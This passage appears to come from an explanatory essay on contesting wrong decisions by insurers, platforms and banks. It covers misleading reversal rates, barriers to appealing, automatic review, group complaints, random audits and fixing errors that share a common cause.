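People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate among appeals can be far higher than the error rate among all decisions. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, 130 of them wrongly, and 52 of the wrongly denied people appeal, along with 13 of the others. If the insurer reverses only the 52 wrong denials, its reversal rate is 80%, although only 13% of its denials were wrong. The reversal rate also leaves out the 78 wrongly denied people who did not appeal.

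A reversal does not always mean the first decision was wrong. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied. The 2019 figures fit this explanation. Patients appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed about 6% of all denials, but the auditors found that only 3% of denials were both wrong and reversed. The comparison is rough because the audit covered one week, 15 insurers and reversals within three months, but perhaps half of the successful appeals concerned denials that were correct given the documents the insurer had at the time.

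Even so, a very high reversal rate is a good reason to investigate. In June 2024, 19 Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover after a hospital stay. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials appealed, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. If nearly all the appealed denials deserved reversal, some of the other 82% probably did too. The reversal rate was 97% for denials by naviHealth, a contractor that handled half of all the requests, so an investigator might start there.

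A low reversal rate does not prove that the original decisions were good either, because reviewers may defend their colleagues, or complaining may be so easy that many people with weak cases do it. The American Hospital Association reports that reversal rates ranged from 14% to 86% among insurers that denied places in rehabilitation hospitals. The patients probably did not differ that much. Some insurers may have made worse initial decisions, and some may have reviewed them more strictly. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) uses the term "forum without standards" for appeals that have no clear criteria for success and leave reviewers with unlimited discretion. A range this wide would be one sign of such a forum.

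TikTok's figures show why it is risky to treat any single number as an error rate. The company removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in the second half of 2025. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that software acted on 93.8% of it without a prior human check, and that the company later confirmed 97.6% of those automated decisions as accurate. That would leave about 2.5 million errors. Yet TikTok reversed 46.2% of its 15.4 million complaint decisions in the same period, or about 7.1 million. The two figures need not contradict each other, because complaints can also concern accounts, restrictions and rejected reports. But nobody can calculate from them what share of TikTok's mistakes the complaints corrected.

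### Why people do not appeal

The most detailed research on people who don't appeal also comes from American health insurance. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* (2025) reports that about half of privately insured adults whose household had experienced a denial had challenged it. Those who didn't challenge it often thought it would make no difference, doubted that they had the right, or did not know whom to contact. According to TechTarget, 45% of people in the foundation's 2023 survey who had not challenged a denial did not know they had a right to appeal, 40% were unsure whom to contact, and 23% did not have time.

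Half is far more than the 11.5% in Medicare Advantage. The survey covered younger people with different insurance, and respondents probably remember denials they challenged better than ones they accepted. Some may also have counted a phone call as a challenge.

People who expected to lose had reason to. Among those who challenged a denial of treatment they had not yet received, only 30% got approval for the recommended care, and another quarter got approval for something else. Most of those who had received an answer had waited at least two weeks.

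Some people face more obstacles to seeking review than others. Gupta (2024), in *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers*, looked at people who had not challenged a medical bill they thought was wrong or unexpected. Over half of those on low incomes, and over half of the younger adults, had not done so because they did not know their rights or whom to contact. The cost of appealing can also deter healthcare providers. In one study cited in *Variation in medical claim denials*, appealing cost providers about half as much as the revenue at stake.

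Social media users gave similar reasons for not appealing. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey by Sarah Myers West in which 230 users had appealed against a platform's decision and 245 had not. Some of those who had not appealed did not know how, and others did not expect a reply. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) covers nearly 350 surveys of drivers in New York whose ride-hailing accounts had been closed. Most had received no warning and could not successfully appeal. A drivers' union collected the surveys, so drivers with a grievance may be over-represented.

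Language is an obvious obstacle, although there is little data on how many people it stops. The Appeals Centre accepts disputes about content in most EU languages but offers its forms in only seven. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Notice of Rights* requires app companies to tell workers about their rights in English and, if the company knows it, in the worker's main language. This costs little for a company that already sends its instructions in that language.

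People who depend on the organisation that made a decision may plausibly fear retaliation, but no survey seems to have measured how many stay silent because of it. *Unchecked Discrimination and Secret Algorithms Fuel Deactivation Crisis Among CA Rideshare Drivers* (Asian Law Caucus, 2023), a survey of 810 California drivers, found widespread fear of losing their accounts. A driver with that fear might well accept a wrong fare rather than draw attention by disputing it. Seattle forbids retaliation against app workers who use their rights, but its law does not cover ride-hailing drivers. There is better evidence that some people fear for their credit rating. Some patients in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups worried that an unpaid bill would damage it while they waited for the insurer's answer, and one man simply paid for his laboratory tests.

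Surveys almost entirely miss people who never learn that a system was involved, because they can't give a reason for not challenging something they don't know about. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) lists failure to notify people among the barriers to contesting algorithmic decisions, along with inadequate explanations and missing information about how to appeal. These people drop out of the formula at *n*, before *a* applies.

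### Reviewing refusals without a request

If an organisation reviews every adverse decision without waiting for a request, *n* and *a* drop out of the formula. Suppose the bank's reviewers catch only 30% of wrong refusals because they work without the applicant's evidence. They would still correct 300 of the 1,000 errors, compared with 64 when applicants have to request a review. The bank could raise the catch rate by asking the applicant one question before the review, such as whether the unpaid debt is hers.

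The drawback is the extra work, as with couriers' accounts. Medicare Advantage insurers would have had to review 4.1 million denials in 2024 instead of about 470,000, and their reviewers would also have overturned some correct denials.

Medicare Advantage has a limited form of automatic review. If an insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. This helps only patients who have already appealed once. Medicaid plans and marketplace plans have no such step. KFF cites the inspector general's suggestion that the step may make Medicare Advantage insurers examine first appeals more carefully, which could help explain why they reverse more denials at that stage. The explanation is sensible, though the three markets differ in other ways.

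### Complaints by organisations

An organisation with staff and experience can complain when individuals would not. Three civil society groups sent the Appeals Centre large numbers of disputes about hate speech that platforms had left online. The centre examined the content in more than 1,000 of these disputes and disagreed with the platform in 68% of those it examined. One of the groups, digiQ, works in Slovakia, which was among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per inhabitant even though the centre has no form in Slovak. The group had probably overcome the language barrier for many people who would not have complained themselves.

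Even so, the centre knew of only a handful of these cases in which the platform had complied with its decision. The centre also decides each dispute separately and makes no general findings about a platform's policies, so a group that proves the same fault 500 times does not automatically get it fixed. A regulator can go further, as the Dutch authority did after French drivers complained jointly about Uber, but that took six years.

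Groups can find hate speech on public pages, but they learn of wrong loan refusals only when applicants come to them. Advice services may do more for these applicants. The Commonwealth Fund describes American consumer assistance programmes that explain rights to patients and help them with disputes. In their first year with federal grants, the programmes recovered more than $18 million for patients. The federal funding has since ended, but programmes still operate in 31 states and Washington, DC.

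### Random audits

An audit of randomly chosen refusals measures the error rate, as random samples do for human checkers, so it shows how much the other remedies achieve. Without the 2019 sample, nobody could have known that insurers were correcting only about a quarter of their wrong denials. The audit also traced the errors to insurers applying clinical criteria that were not in Medicare's rules and asking for more documents when the file already contained enough.

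An audit of 250 files directly helps very few patients. The insurer reversed a few denials because it noticed the mistakes while preparing the files. Everyone else benefits only if the insurer changes how it decides. A regulator or another outsider should choose the sample, since an organisation that picks its own files can leave out those that would reflect badly on it.

### Correcting the same error for everyone

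The easiest way to help people who never ask for a review is to fix the errors found in the reviews of people who do. One Medicare Advantage insurer rejected a $108 bill for physiotherapy because its software had picked the wrong tax number for the clinic, which made the clinic appear to be out of network. The insurer discovered this only when the inspector general asked for the file. It then reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other bills, and started work on an automated fix.

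The effect on the formula can be large. If *x* is the share of errors that reviews correct directly, and *g* is the share of the remaining errors that the organisation finds by searching for the same causes, the total is:

*x* + (1 − *x*) × *g*

In the bank's case, *x* is 6.4%. Suppose the 64 successful reviews reveal that the software matches debts by name without checking dates of birth, and that this fault also caused half of the other 936 wrong refusals. If the bank searches its files and corrects those 468 as well, it will have corrected 532 errors, or 53%, although only 80 people asked for a review.

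This works only for errors with a common cause. It also requires the bank to record why it reversed each decision, fix the software, search old cases, and contact people who have not complained. An organisation has most reason to skip the last step, because each letter may cost it money. A regulator can help by collecting the data itself. In 2026, the inspector general recommended that the federal Medicare agency regularly gather data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor, to spot suspicious patterns of denials.

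Training a model directly on reversed decisions is riskier than looking for the cause of the reversals, because people who appeal successfully are not a random sample of those who received wrong decisions. If young people and people on low incomes appeal less often, the model will mostly learn to correct errors about older and richer applicants, and will treat everyone else's unchallenged refusals as correct. A bank that wants to retrain its model should therefore add cases from a random audit.
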